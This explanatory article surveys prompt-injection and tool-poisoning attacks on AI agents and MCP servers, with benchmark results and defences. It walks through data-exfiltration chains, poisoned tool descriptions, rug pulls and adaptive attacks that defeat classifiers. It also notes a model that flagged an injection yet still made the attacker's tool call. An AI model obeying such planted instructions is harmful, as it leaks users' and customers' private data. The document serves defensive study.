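2. The user asks ChatGPT to do something with Gmail, and the model reads the email.
3. The model finds the data the attacker wants, puts it in lower case and replaces each space with a symbol.
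4. It opens the matching links one after another, and the log of the attacker's site spells out the data.

With 26 letters, ten digits and one symbol for spaces, 370 links cover any text of up to ten characters. ChatGPT never changes an address, so it complies with the limit, but the links it chooses reveal the data. Radware reported the attack in September 2025. OpenAI fixed it on 16 December without giving details, according to TechRadar's *This 'ZombieAgent' zero click vulnerability allows for silent account takeover*. Radware's attack was a demonstration, but it targeted ChatGPT itself, with the kind of connections ordinary users make.

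A list of permitted addresses may not stop data from being stolen. The Decoder's *Claude Cowork hit with file-stealing prompt injection days after Anthropic's launch* reports a test by the security firm PromptArmor on Anthropic's assistant for working with files, which ran code in a sandbox that could still contact Anthropic's own API. Hidden text in a document made Claude upload the user's largest file to that API with the attacker's API key. The sandbox allowed the upload because it checked only the destination address, so the file arrived in the attacker's account.

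Check Point, another security firm, found a way to get data out of a ChatGPT sandbox that had no direct internet access. TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages* explains that sandboxes for different customers all installed software from one internal service. Each sandbox could attach notes to the packages there and read notes left by the others. After the victim opened a prompt or shared conversation from the attacker, ChatGPT fetched the victim's Gmail data and left it in these notes for the attacker's session. OpenAI has blocked this method.

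### The trifecta in the support assistant

The support assistant meets all three conditions: it can read customer records through `run_query`, it reads tickets written by strangers, and it can send data out through `post_reply`. Untrusted text can also enter through any other field that customers fill in, such as a company name or a delivery note.

An attacker could open a ticket that asks for an invoice and also contains instructions for the model. When an employee tells the assistant to work through the open tickets, `run_query` returns the attacker's ticket with the others. If the model follows the instructions, it runs another query for other customers' names and payments, then calls `post_reply`, which writes the results to the attacker's ticket. The assistant used the same tools in the same order to answer the woman who believed the firm had charged her twice. Depending on the credential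 the server uses, the attacker could reach the records of all 40,000 customers or only the 25 assigned to the employee on duty.

Removing `post_reply` would leave other ways out, depending on what else the firm has connected and how its chat program displays answers:

| Way out | How the data leaves | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| `run_query`, if its account can write | The model adds a message to the ticket in the database | The attacker, on the firm's website |
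| `translate` | The model adds customer records to the text for translation | The translation company |
| A web search tool | The model uses private details as search terms | The search company |
| An image in the answer | The employee's chat program requests the image | The owner of the image's address |
| A link in the answer | The employee clicks it | The owner of the link's address |

The firm can't easily remove the assistant's access to customer records or tickets. Without the records, the assistant couldn't find out whether someone had paid twice, and without the tickets it would have nothing to do. The most practical option is to block the ways data can leave. The firm could give `run_query` a read-only account, stop the chat program from loading outside images, and have an employee send each reply, though that employee would still have to notice another customer's details in a long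 draft. Developers can also split the work so that the model reading a stranger's ticket has no access to other customers' records.

### How many public tools an attacker could combine

In *Parasites in the Toolchain* (2025, first titled *Mind Your Server*), Zhao, Hou and colleagues counted how many public MCP tools could supply each leg. They collected 1,360 servers with 12,230 tools from two online directories and a public list, keeping only servers that a single command can install and start.

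A language model read each tool's description and arguments and flagged possible risks. After human reviewers checked its judgments, 5,666 tools remained. The researchers then had an agent in Cursor call these tools, where possible with planted data such as a fake secret, to see whether each one really took in outside text, read private data or sent it out. Reviewers checked the results and confirmed at least one of these abilities in 1,062 tools, or 8.7% of the original total.

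| Ability | Tools | Servers |
|---|---|---|
| Takes in text from outside | 487 | 128 |
| Reads private data | 406 | 155 |
| Sends data out | 190 | 96 |
| All three | 2 | 2 |
| At least one | 1,062 | 370 |

Most of these tools work as their developers intended. A tool that sends email has to send data out, and it gives an attacker little by itself. Only two servers offered all three abilities, so an attacker usually depends on the user having connected several servers. Ten servers chosen at random from the 1,360 would have roughly a one-in-five chance of providing all three abilities between them. But real users don't choose at random, and many hosts can already read files or browse the web without any added server.

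The true share of usable tools is probably higher than 8.7%. About 30% of the servers required accounts with outside services that Zhao and colleagues found hard to obtain, and others needed complex software such as a separate database. These probably include servers that connect to companies' private systems. Individual classifications are less certain. For example, the paper lists nine tools on a server for Hacker News, a discussion site, only as ways to send data, but also discusses the server as a source of outside text.

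To test whether the tools work together, Zhao and colleagues built ten chains, each with one tool per leg. Nine combined randomly chosen tools from different servers, and the tenth used only a Microsoft 365 server. A user made an ordinary request, such as fetching a web page, and the page or message contained the attacker's instructions. Cursor ran all the calls without asking for approval.

Nine of the ten chains leaked data at least once in ten trials, and 36 of the 100 trials succeeded. The most successful chain, which read a web page, opened a local file and sent its contents through Gmail, worked eight times. A chain that queried a database and posted the result in a ticket tracker worked once. The chain that never worked was meant to move work plans into the name of a music collection. Zhao and colleagues concluded that attacks succeed more often when the tools have related functions.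 In a further test, the Gmail chain never succeeded against GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5, but it succeeded most of the time against DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

### Harms that don't require a way out

Removing one part of the trifecta prevents data theft by this route, but injected text can cause other damage. If the support assistant's database account has write access, an attacker could submit a ticket that tells the model to delete the payments table. This attack requires only untrusted text and a tool that can make changes, so the model wouldn't have to read private data or send anything to the attacker.

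Zhao and colleagues describe two similar attacks, which they leave for future study. In one, a message in a chat channel makes the model run a command that gives the attacker control of the user's computer. In the other, the model writes a command into a file that the computer reads whenever the user opens a terminal window, so the attacker's program keeps running after the conversation ends. Coding agents are an obvious target. In *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents*, Muncaster (2026) reports that researchers at Tenet Security found a way to trick these agents into running arbitrary code.

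Injected text can also outlast the session in which the model reads it. TechRadar reports that in another version of ZombieAgent, the attacker's instructions entered ChatGPT's memory, which carries information into later conversations. Memory could therefore bring untrusted text into a conversation that contains private data, even if the user tries to keep the two separate. Radware also described a version that used the victim's mailbox to spread the instructions to other people.

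A model that can only read may still mislead its user. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* covers research that the security company Barracuda published on 7 October about emails from a real phishing campaign. The emails carried a malicious attachment for the recipient and hidden instructions for the recipient's AI assistant. If the assistant followed the instructions, its summary of the inbox would present the email as legitimate or urgent. Barracuda also described an invoice email with hidden instructions to add a false priority task for changing a supplier's payment details. An employee who trusted the summary could then send money to the attacker. The article gives no figures for how many assistants followed the instructions or how widespread the campaign was.

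## Malicious servers and misleading tool descriptions

An attacker who runs a server can get instructions to the model before it calls any tool, because the host puts the server's tool descriptions into the model's context. Instructions from an attacker who doesn't run a server reach the model only when a tool returns them.

When a host connects to several servers, the protocol keeps the connections separate, but the host gives the model all their tool descriptions as text in one list. The model reads the description of the translation company's `translate` tool the same way it reads that of the firm's own `post_reply`, and nothing stops a description from referring to other tools. *MCP-ITP* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) notes that hosts typically load this list into the system prompt, the opening instructions, which models learn to give more authority than ordinary data. Each description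 stays there throughout the task, even if the model never calls the tool.

### Instructions in a description

Suppose the translation company in the support example is malicious. Its attack could proceed as follows:

1. The firm's developers connect the company's server. The description of `translate` explains the tool, then presents an extra step as a requirement for every task: the model must pass the conversation to a second tool that keeps records.
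2. The host puts both descriptions into the context.
3. An employee tells the assistant to work through the open tickets.
4. The model fetches tickets and payment records with `run_query`.
5. Before it answers, the model calls the record-keeping tool and fills the arguments with what it has read.
6. The translation company reads the arguments.

The company had no access to the database, but the model read the records with the firm's credential and sent them to the company through a tool the firm had installed.

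*Log-To-Leak* (Hu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested what makes such an instruction work. With GPT-4o and the GitHub server, an instruction that only named the extra tool succeeded in at most 12.4% of runs. Success reached 66.8% with the best version, which also specified when to call the tool, gave an official-sounding reason and described the call as mandatory. Two injection methods from earlier research, which Hu and colleagues adapted to this setting, succeeded in less than 5% of runs. Text that misleads a model when it appears in a tool's result may therefore have little effect in a tool's description.

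### Influence on another server's tools

A description can also change how the model uses a tool on a different server. The description of `translate` might include a false claim that every reply must contain certain account details or go to a particular ticket. The model would then call the firm's own `post_reply` with the firm's credential. The translation company's server would receive no call, so a program that watched only calls to untrusted servers would miss the attack. Li and colleagues call this implicit tool poisoning.

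Each added server gives an attacker more tools to misuse. In *Breaking the Protocol*, Maloyan and Namiot (2026) connected models to several servers and put one under an attacker's control. Attacks succeeded in 58.4% of cases with two servers and 78.3% with five. The three models tested date from 2024, so the increase is more informative than the rates.

### Names that look alike

Two servers may offer tools with the same name, such as `send_email`, and the host's software has to handle the conflict. In *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, Shaikh and Montaruli (2026) used a copied name in 14 of their 45 attack scenarios. One framework, Pydantic AI, refused to register a second tool with the same name. Its developers had not built this check as a defence against poisoning, but it stopped 250 test runs before anything reached the model. Pydantic AI's overall attack success rate was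 16.6%, against 23% to 26% for most of the other frameworks.

Five other frameworks failed or dropped one of the tools when two tools had the same name. For these, Shaikh and Montaruli wrote test code that kept the malicious version. These results show what happens when the attacker's definition is kept, but not how often that would happen in ordinary use.

An attacker can also imitate the name of a whole server. Public package registries let anyone publish software under a name one letter different from a popular one. Maloyan and Namiot surveyed 127 installation guides for MCP servers, and 73% told readers to run code directly from a GitHub address without verifying it. A reader who copies an attacker's lookalike address into such a command runs the attacker's program immediately.

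### Definitions that change after approval

Users approve the tools a server lists when they connect it, but the server can return different definitions later. Security researchers call this a rug pull. The protocol lets a server notify the host when its tool list changes so the host can fetch the new one, but a malicious operator can change the list without sending the notification.

A changed tool definition reaches the model when the host next fetches the server's tool list. All twelve set-ups that Shaikh and Montaruli tested fetched the list at most once per session, so a change made during a task took effect in the next session. OpenAI's API reuses the list as long as it remains in the context. If one developer continues an old conversation and a colleague starts a new one, their models can therefore use different definitions of the same tool.

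Caching the tool list delays both an attack and its remedy. If the operator of a hijacked server removes a poisoned description, sessions that have already loaded it keep using it. An investigator who opens a new session would see only the clean version, so they need the list from the affected session to find out what the model read.

The cached copy contains only the tool's definition. The operator of a remote server can change the code behind the tool at any time, and the next call runs the new code under the old description.

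### The WhatsApp demonstration

In April 2025 Invariant Labs demonstrated an attack in which a malicious server changed a tool definition and influenced another server's tools. The researchers wrote the malicious server and connected it to a user's agent that already had access to a legitimate server for reading and sending WhatsApp messages.

1. The malicious server offers one harmless tool, which returns a fact of the day. The user approves it.
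2. The next time the server starts, it returns a new description for this tool, with instructions about the WhatsApp tools.
3. The user asks the agent to do something with WhatsApp.
4. The model reads the user's message history through the honest server and puts it into a message to the attacker's phone number.
5. The honest server sends the message.

The model never had to call the malicious tool. WhatsApp's encryption offered no protection, because the agent was reading and sending messages from the user's own account. The host asked for approval before sending, but the stolen text was outside the visible part of the window. *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that users of Claude Desktop and Cline, a coding agent, also had to scroll sideways to see long arguments in full.

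The researchers attacked their own set-up and showed that the attack was possible with a working WhatsApp server and an ordinary host.

### The `postmark-mcp` package

The `postmark-mcp` package was a real case of misuse. It let a model send email through Postmark, a service that sends email for other companies' software, but its developer had no connection with Postmark. The package was available on npm, a public collection of JavaScript packages.

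The first fifteen versions worked as users expected, so a review at that stage would have found nothing wrong. In September 2025, version 1.0.16 added one line of code that sent a blind copy of every email to an outside address. The intended recipient still received the email, and the model still received a normal result. After the discovery, the developer removed the package from npm, but this did not stop the copies already installed.

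Koi Security, which reported the package, estimated that about 300 organizations were using it. It assumed that a fifth of roughly 1,500 weekly downloads led to active use, so the true figure could be much lower or higher.

In this attack, the theft happened in the server's code, after the model had chosen a suitable tool and filled in the arguments correctly. Unlike the WhatsApp attack, it did not depend on misleading the model, so a model that resisted every hidden instruction would have leaked the same emails.

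It is harder to say how many real servers contain poisoned descriptions. Huang and colleagues cite an analysis of 1,899 open-source servers that found signs of tool poisoning in 5.5% of them. That figure may include many false alarms, because honest descriptions often contain instructions too, such as a note to use another tool first. Shaikh and Montaruli ran a simple scanner on 125 harmless descriptions, and it flagged 7.2% of them.

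### What the benchmarks measure

MCPTox (2025), an early large test, placed poisoned tool descriptions alongside 353 real tools from 45 working servers. According to Huang and colleagues, the attacks succeeded 72.8% of the time against OpenAI's o1-mini, the most vulnerable of the 20 models tested. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused most often, but in less than 3% of cases. Newer models have since replaced both.

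Li and colleagues used language models to write the tool descriptions for 548 of the MCPTox cases. One model wrote a description, another judged whether it looked malicious, and a third served as the target. The first model then revised the description based on the results. This raised the attack success rate from 48.2% to 84.2% against GPT-3.5-turbo but made almost no difference against DeepSeek-R1.

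*ContextLeak* (Jia, Wang et al., 2026) used reinforcement learning to train a model to write tool descriptions. These descriptions make a tool look like the natural first step in any task, and make private context look like information the tool needs to work properly. They contain no open command to steal anything, so they are hard to distinguish from clumsy or ambitious marketing.

| Study | Test | What counts as success | Success rate |
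|---|---|---|---|
| MCPTox | 20 models | The model requests the call the attacker wants | Up to 72.8% |
| Li and colleagues | 12 model settings | The model calls a legitimate tool of the attacker's choice and leaves the poisoned tool unused | 7.4% to 84.2% |
| Jia and colleagues | 7 models in the main tests | The model calls the malicious tool; a separate score measures how much context it passes | 56% to 92% |
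| Hu and colleagues | 4 models with 5 servers | The model adds a call to the attacker's logging tool directly after its last legitimate call | 62.6% to 100% |
| Shaikh and Montaruli | 18 models in 12 set-ups | The attacker's call goes out, or the attacker's address receives a request | 0.4% to 49.7%, depending on the model |

The same model's results differ widely between studies, so these rates cannot be used to rank attacks or show a trend over time. DeepSeek-R1 failed in 66.7% of cases in Li and colleagues' study but only 3.6% in Shaikh and Montaruli's. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, made the extra logging call in at least 84.9% of runs on every server that Hu and colleagues tested, and failed in 38.1% of runs in the cross-framework study.

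Much of this difference probably comes from the choice of attacks. Li and colleagues revised each description until it worked well. Shaikh and Montaruli gave every model the same 45 scenarios, including weak ones such as instructions in invisible characters, which failed in all 209 attempts. Many of the scenarios also came from published work, so some models may have seen similar attacks in training.

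The studies also treat unusable answers differently. Hu and colleagues left out two combinations in which GPT-5 never produced a valid tool call, because its 0% score there reflected broken calls rather than resistance. Shaikh and Montaruli did not measure how well their models did the tasks without an attack, so a low rate in their study could partly reflect poor tool use.

In tests by Li and colleagues, reasoning seemed to make models easier to mislead. Attacks succeeded against Qwen3-32B 28.8% of the time with its reasoning mode off and 69.9% with it on, and two other sizes of the model showed the same pattern. This may be because a model that plans its steps is more likely to notice a false requirement and include it in the plan. The evidence is limited to one model family and a single run of each test.

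Hu and colleagues also found that the attack changed the completion rate of users' tasks by no more than 6.63 percentage points in 16 of 18 combinations of model and server. The logging calls usually recorded the user's request, the server's response and the model's answer accurately. The attack also worked in two finished products, Cursor with GPT-5.1 and Claude Desktop with Claude Sonnet 4.5. When Jia and colleagues tried their own attack on Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6, the model chose the malicious tool from a set of 20 in 22 of 100 cases.

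### The cross-framework study

In a study from a November 2026 workshop, Shaikh and Montaruli examined whether the software around a model offers any protection. Each run had an honest server with file and web tools, a malicious server, and a folder with a planted secret. The user requested something harmless. A separate program recorded whether any request reached the attacker's address, so the researchers could tell whether data had actually left or the model had only tried to send it.

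Of the 9,215 runs that produced a verdict, 2,113 (22.9%) counted as successful attacks. The planted secret reached the separate program in only 255 runs (2.8%), but this lower figure leaves out many attacks that would have worked in practice. In 1,067 runs, the model called a tool on the malicious server, which recorded the call and made no further request. A real attacker would already have received the call's arguments.

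In nine of the twelve set-ups, including one that used OpenAI's API with no framework, attacks succeeded between 23.4% and 26.1% of the time. The researchers read the frameworks' code and found none that checked descriptions for instructions. Success rates varied much more by model, from 0.4% of runs with Claude Fable 5 to 12.4% with GPT-5.5 and 49.7% with Amazon Nova Pro.

Claude Sonnet 5 failed in only ten runs, but in four of them it identified the text as a prompt injection and still made the tool call the attacker wanted. Someone who read only the model's comments might think it had refused.

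### Whether MCP itself raises the risk

Maloyan and Namiot claim that MCP's design raises attack success by 23–41% over equivalent integrations without it. For their baseline, they gave the models the same tools as direct function calls, with the same injected texts and prompting and matched network delays. The test used 847 attack scenarios with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B.

| Attack | Function calls | MCP | Difference in percentage points |
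|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions in retrieved content | 31.2% | 47.8% | 16.6 |
| Manipulated tool results | 28.4% | 52.1% | 23.7 |
| Influence from one server to another | 19.7% | 61.3% | 41.6 |
| Overall | 26.4% | 52.8% | 26.4 |

The claimed range is therefore in percentage points, and it omits the smallest of the three differences. In relative terms, the overall rate doubled. Another attack used sampling, an MCP feature that lets a server request text from the host's model. Function calls have no such feature, so this attack had no baseline. If the overall rate for MCP includes this attack, the last row compares rates for different sets of attacks.

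The experiment can show that these MCP set-ups were easier to attack than these function-call set-ups, but it cannot identify the cause. A model receives only text, not the protocol that delivered it, so for the results to differ, the hosts must have given the model different text or arranged it differently. The study did not vary these details one at a time. The largest difference is also the hardest to interpret, because direct function calls do not involve separate servers and the paper does not explain how the baseline represented those servers.

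Shaikh and Montaruli's study found similar results across frameworks, which suggests that the software around the model often matters little. But every set-up received its tools through MCP, so the study does not test whether MCP itself makes a difference. MCP clearly makes it easy to load tool descriptions written by strangers. A developer who copied the same descriptions into direct function calls would bring in the same instructions.

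### What an honest operator receives

Even an honest operator receives private data, as the translation company did when the model sent it a customer's full ticket. The operator of a remote server also sees when calls arrive and, if employees log in individually, who made them. Huang and colleagues describe research in which a server inferred users' private information from the pattern of their tool calls, without access to the underlying data.

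Data sent to an MCP server falls under that server's policies on retention and storage location, according to OpenAI's developer guide. A firm may have an agreement under which OpenAI keeps none of its data, or keeps it only in Europe, but the translation company that operates the server is not a party to that agreement. It might keep requests for months to investigate errors, store them on another continent or pass them to a supplier.

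If a customer asks the firm to delete her data, the firm can remove her from its own database and delete the conversation with the model, but the translation company still has its copy. To get that copy deleted, the firm must know which calls contained her details and have an agreement that requires the translation company to delete them. A local server can create the same problem if it forwards its arguments to an outside service.

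Before connecting a server, the firm should therefore find out what data the operator logs, where and for how long it keeps them, and who else receives them. The answers also help the firm assess tool descriptions like those in *ContextLeak*. Whether a request for the whole conversation comes from a thief or from a company that wants better translations, the firm can refuse to connect a tool that asks for more than it needs.

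### Ways of vetting a server

OpenAI advises preferring servers run by the company whose service they connect to, which would have ruled out `postmark-mcp`. Using an official server removes an intermediary, and the company already holds the data in its own service. But the model may still send that company information from other sources, and an official server can return text written by strangers or contain the kinds of software flaws described earlier. Many smaller services also have no official server.

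Registries can make impersonation harder by checking that a publisher controls the account or web domain it claims. This check does not show that the publisher is honest, since an attacker can also register a domain. Li and colleagues note that the public marketplaces for MCP tools have no common security review. A listing may therefore mean only that someone submitted the server.

Pinning protects against changes to a tool's definition after the first connection. When the host first connects to a server, it stores a hash, a short value that changes if the text does, of each tool's description and argument list. Each time it fetches the tool list again, it compares the new hashes with the stored ones and blocks any tool whose definition has changed until someone reviews it. This would have caught the new description in the WhatsApp demonstration. Pinning does not protect against a definition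 that was malicious from the start.

Pinning definitions would not have detected the change to `postmark-mcp` either, because it was in the code. For local servers, a developer can also pin the package version. Anyone who had stayed on version 1.0.15 would not have received the line that copied emails. But a pinned package also doesn't receive security fixes, so someone has to review and install updates. With a remote server, the user can pin only the definitions, because the operator controls the code.

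If a review misses malicious instructions in a tool definition, pinning the definition keeps them in place. Shaikh and Montaruli's scanner looked for instruction patterns, encoded text and unusual length, and it rejected 20 of their 45 scenarios. In some of the others, the instructions were in tool results, where a scan of descriptions cannot find them. Six of the scanner's nine false alarms came from descriptions that legitimately mentioned a related tool. Flagging only references to tools on other servers might cause fewer false alarms, but it would miss attacks that name no tool.

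Scanners that use language models have not solved the problem. Jia and colleagues tested four detectors, including one built for MCP, on their malicious tool descriptions, and the detectors missed 97% to 100% of the malicious tools. In tests by Hu and colleagues, one detector caught 91 of 100 poisoned descriptions but also flagged 85.5% of harmless ones. Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard reads a server's code and descriptions and can also test the server while it runs. Li and colleagues optimized poisoned descriptions to avoid detection, and AI-Infra-Guard flagged at most 1% of them. Hidden instructions can also manipulate a scanner of this type, so AI-Infra-Guard treats everything it inspects as untrusted (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, *Securing the AI Agent*, 2026).

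Cryptographic signatures can prove who published a tool definition and that nobody has altered it since. Maloyan and Namiot propose an extension called AttestMCP, in which recognized authorities certify servers and each message carries proof of its origin. They acknowledge that a certified server can still send malicious content, and that the extension offers little protection when a user first installs a malicious server that has never used AttestMCP.

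AttestMCP reduced attack success from 52.8% to 12.4% in tests, but signatures are only part of its design. It also asks the user before data moves between servers, and the tests assumed that users read these requests carefully. The paper's results for this measure are hard to reconcile. It reports that AttestMCP reduced the success rate of cross-server attacks to 8.7%, but in a separate test, asking the user left 31.7% of attacks successful, and only a complete ban on such transfers achieved 8.7%. Under that ban, the models completed 61.8% of their tasks, compared with 94.2% without restrictions.

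Developers disagree about who should do this vetting. Shaikh and Montaruli sent five reports to four organizations, which rejected all of them. The maintainers of the MCP software development kit replied that protection comes from "host-side review of tool calls, not a notification the attacker controls". LangChain said its library should pass descriptions on unchanged. Microsoft pointed to documentation that tells developers to connect only trusted servers. Deepset, which makes the Haystack framework, expects users to vet a server as they would any other outside service, but agreed to explain the risk more clearly.

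The vendors reasonably object to scanning descriptions in every library, since the scanner missed more than half of the scenarios and would block some legitimate tools. This objection does not apply to comparing hashes or rejecting duplicate names, because neither requires software to interpret a description. A firm that builds its own host can add both checks without waiting for the vendors.

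## Training models and filtering text to resist hidden instructions

Vetting can keep out a malicious server, but the support assistant still has to read tickets from strangers, which may contain hidden instructions. Two defences against these instructions leave the assistant's tools and permissions unchanged. The model's developer can train it to give less authority to instructions from less trusted sources. The host can also run classifiers, which label text as safe or suspicious, on the model's inputs and the tool calls it proposes.

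A firm has little control over either defence. It can choose a model and switch filters on, but the provider does the training, so the firm depends on published tests to judge how well its model resists hidden instructions.

### Ranking instructions by their source

A host labels each message in the context with a role, such as developer, user or tool. Developer messages take precedence over user messages, according to OpenAI's *Safety in building agents*. Text from outside, such as a ticket, should not lead the model to go beyond what the user asked for.

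To teach this ranking, developers build practice conversations in which instructions conflict. For example, a user might ask for a summary of a document that contains an instruction to forward the user's emails. Training reinforces outputs that summarize the document without forwarding the emails. After many such conversations, the model is less likely to follow instructions with a low-ranking label.

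People can't write enough good practice attacks by hand, so OpenAI trained another model to write them. Its paper *GPT-Red* (2026) describes this attacker, which learns through self-play, getting better at breaking a model while that model gets better at resisting. OpenAI continued the approach with GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026.

The ranking can fail even if the model has learned it well. An attacker may write text that imitates a message from the developer, or text that doesn't conflict with any other instruction. For example, a ticket might claim that the firm's procedure requires certain account details in every reply. This doesn't contradict the employee's request to answer the tickets, so the ranking gives the model little reason to reject the claim.

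The attacker's text may also carry a high-priority label, as when the host puts a malicious server's tool descriptions in the system prompt. Developers can cause the same problem by pasting a customer's words into a developer message. OpenAI warns that doing so gives attackers the highest degree of control, and advises developers to put such text in user messages.

### Classifiers before and after the model

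A classifier can check text at several points in a tool call, but it usually lacks some information it would need to be sure.

| When it runs | What it checks | What it may not know |
|---|---|---|
| When the host connects a server | Tool names, descriptions and arguments | Whether an odd instruction has an honest purpose |
| After a tool returns a result | The ticket, email or web page | What the user asked for |
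| Before a call goes out | The chosen tool and its arguments | Whose data the arguments contain and who will read them |

Classifiers for tool descriptions did badly in the tests described earlier. Many classifiers for tool results are small language models trained on harmless text and known injections. They need little compute, but an attack can get past them if it doesn't resemble a known injection or look obviously harmful.

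Anthropic combines two of these checks. Its probes inspect tool results before the model acts on them, and the "auto mode" in some products adds a classifier that blocks potentially dangerous calls. An attack then has to get past both, which helps most when the two checks fail for different reasons. But in the support assistant, an injection that looks like an ordinary procedure could lead to a `post_reply` call that looks like an ordinary reply, and both checks could miss it.

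False alarms limit how strict a classifier can be. Suppose one ticket in 10,000 contains an attack, and a classifier catches 90% of attacks but wrongly flags 1% of harmless tickets. Out of 10,000 tickets, it would flag about 100 harmless ones and probably the one attack, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred would be real.

Discarding flagged text also removes the data in it. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) reports a test of PromptGuard, a widely used classifier, on a small model. PromptGuard blocked most attacks, but the agent then finished the user's task only 16.19% of the time. An attacker who can't steal anything may therefore still be able to prevent the agent from finishing its task.

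### Attackers who adapt to the defence

Early tests of these defences mostly used fixed attacks. AgentDojo, published in 2024, set the pattern by having a model do everyday tasks with simulated tools and planting instructions in some of the tool results. A low attack success rate on such a test shows that the model resists those attacks, but a real attacker who fails can try a different one.

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against attackers who adapted to them. The researchers, several of them from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, had attackers repeatedly write a text, try it on the defended model, score the result and revise the text. In some tests another language model wrote the attacks, and in others people did, in a competition with more than 500 participants. Most of the defences were originally published with attack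 success rates near zero, but the adaptive attackers' success rate exceeded 90% for most of the 12.

Some of the 12 defences protect against jailbreaks, in which users themselves try to get forbidden content from the model. These are the results for defences against prompt injection that are closest to the two approaches in this section:

| Defence | Method | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
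| Spotlighting | Marks which text to trust | Over 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the outside text | Over 95% |
| StruQ | Trains the model on attacks | Every case tested |
| Meta SecAlign | Trains the model on attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Classify text | Over 90% for each |
| PIGuard | Classifies text | 71% |

AgentDojo's fixed attacks had succeeded 2% of the time against Meta SecAlign and as little as 1% of the time against the two defences that only change the prompt. Microsoft still uses Spotlighting as one of several layers of defence, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*.

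The successful attacks exploited the weaknesses described above. Many attacks on StruQ imitated system-level messages. One attack on Prompt Sandwiching presented the harmful step as a prerequisite for the user's task, so repeating the task didn't help. The classifiers often missed attacks that read like ordinary office policies, and a threshold strict enough to catch them would have caused many more false alarms.

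Another defence, MELON, runs the model a second time on the same tool results but asks it only to summarize them. If the model makes the same tool call in both runs, the call probably came from the data rather than the user. Adaptive attacks still succeeded 76% of the time, and 95% when the attacker knew how MELON worked and wrote text that had no effect during the summary run.

These rates don't predict how often a stranger's ticket would succeed. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power and, for the classifiers, the confidence score after each attempt. Someone who submits a ticket through a web form gets neither, but could practise first on their own copy of an open model or classifier. Nasr and colleagues still consider classifiers useful against unsophisticated attacks, but found that stacking several didn't solve the problem.

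They also concluded that training only helps if it generates new attacks as the model improves, as self-play does. A 2026 study shows that even then, the number of attacks is a poor guide to how well the model will resist new ones. According to Help Net Security, researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH retrained two copies of the same small model, one on 7,132 working attacks from one tool and the other on 4,282 from another. They then tried new attacks on 40 tasks that had already proved vulnerable. The most effective of these attacks succeeded in 19 tasks against the model trained on the larger collection, and in 11 against the other.

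The test was small, but the larger collection gave the weaker defence in three of four set-ups. The researchers think this is because an attack tool keeps rewording a trick that works, so the model trains on thousands of versions of a few techniques. Their own system, PIPETTE, rewards the attack tool for finding new techniques and trains the model to check whether each action serves the user's request. Standard attacks then succeeded less than 0.5% of the time, and one retrained model completed slightly more of the ordinary tasks than before. Attackers who revised their text about 250 times still succeeded on up to 10% of the 40 vulnerable tasks.

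### How well current models resist

The most widely reported test comes from Gray Swan, a security firm that worked with the UK and US governments' AI institutes and several model developers. It collects attacks through public competitions. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) reports that 464 people made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 models, and every model failed at least once. Gray Swan selects attacks that worked on several models and tries them on new models in coding, computer use and ordinary tool use. A model's score is the probability that at least one of a given number of attempts succeeds.

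Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, the safety document released with the model, reports results on 1,130 of these attacks. OpenAI used a set of 1,810 in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Gray Swan began publishing its own results in late 2026. It keeps the test items in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* private so that they don't end up in training data. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* and Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* give some of the figures.

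| Model | Success within 15 attempts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | Anthropic |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% | Anthropic |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% | Anthropic |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% | Anthropic |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% | Anthropic |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.0% | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra | 8.5% | OpenAI |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 2.3% | iAfrica |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 2.5% | iAfrica |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64.7% | Fakti.bg |
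| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | 94.3% | iAfrica |

GPT-5.6 Sol appears twice because the two developers used different sets of attacks, and its rates differ by seven percentage points. Small differences between rows from different sources therefore mean little. Anthropic also tested its own models without additional safeguards but tested the others through their public services, which may include some. OpenAI tested Astra with safeguards on. The tracker also covers Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic's September 2026 model. iAfrica places Anthropic's models close behind Google's two but gives no separate injection figure for Opus 5.5.

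The gap between the best models and the two open-weight models at the bottom is too large to be explained by such details. A firm that runs an open-weight model on its own machines to keep customer data in-house may therefore be choosing one that is much easier to hijack.

All of these rates come from attacks that people wrote against earlier models. These are fixed tests of the kind Nasr and colleagues criticized, although their attacks are much better than those in older tests. Anthropic therefore also uses attackers that adapt. For coding and computer use it runs Shade, a Gray Swan tool that learns from its attempts, and for browsing it uses attacks by professional testers. The table shows the results for Claude Opus 5 with reasoning switched on.

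| Setting | Attempts per scenario | Without safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 200 | 0.56% of attempts, 13 of 40 scenarios | 0.18%, 4 of 40 |
| Computer use | 200 | 0.54%, 1 of 14 | 0.25%, 1 of 14 |
| Browsing | 10 | 3.70%, 11 of 129 | 0%, 0 of 129 |

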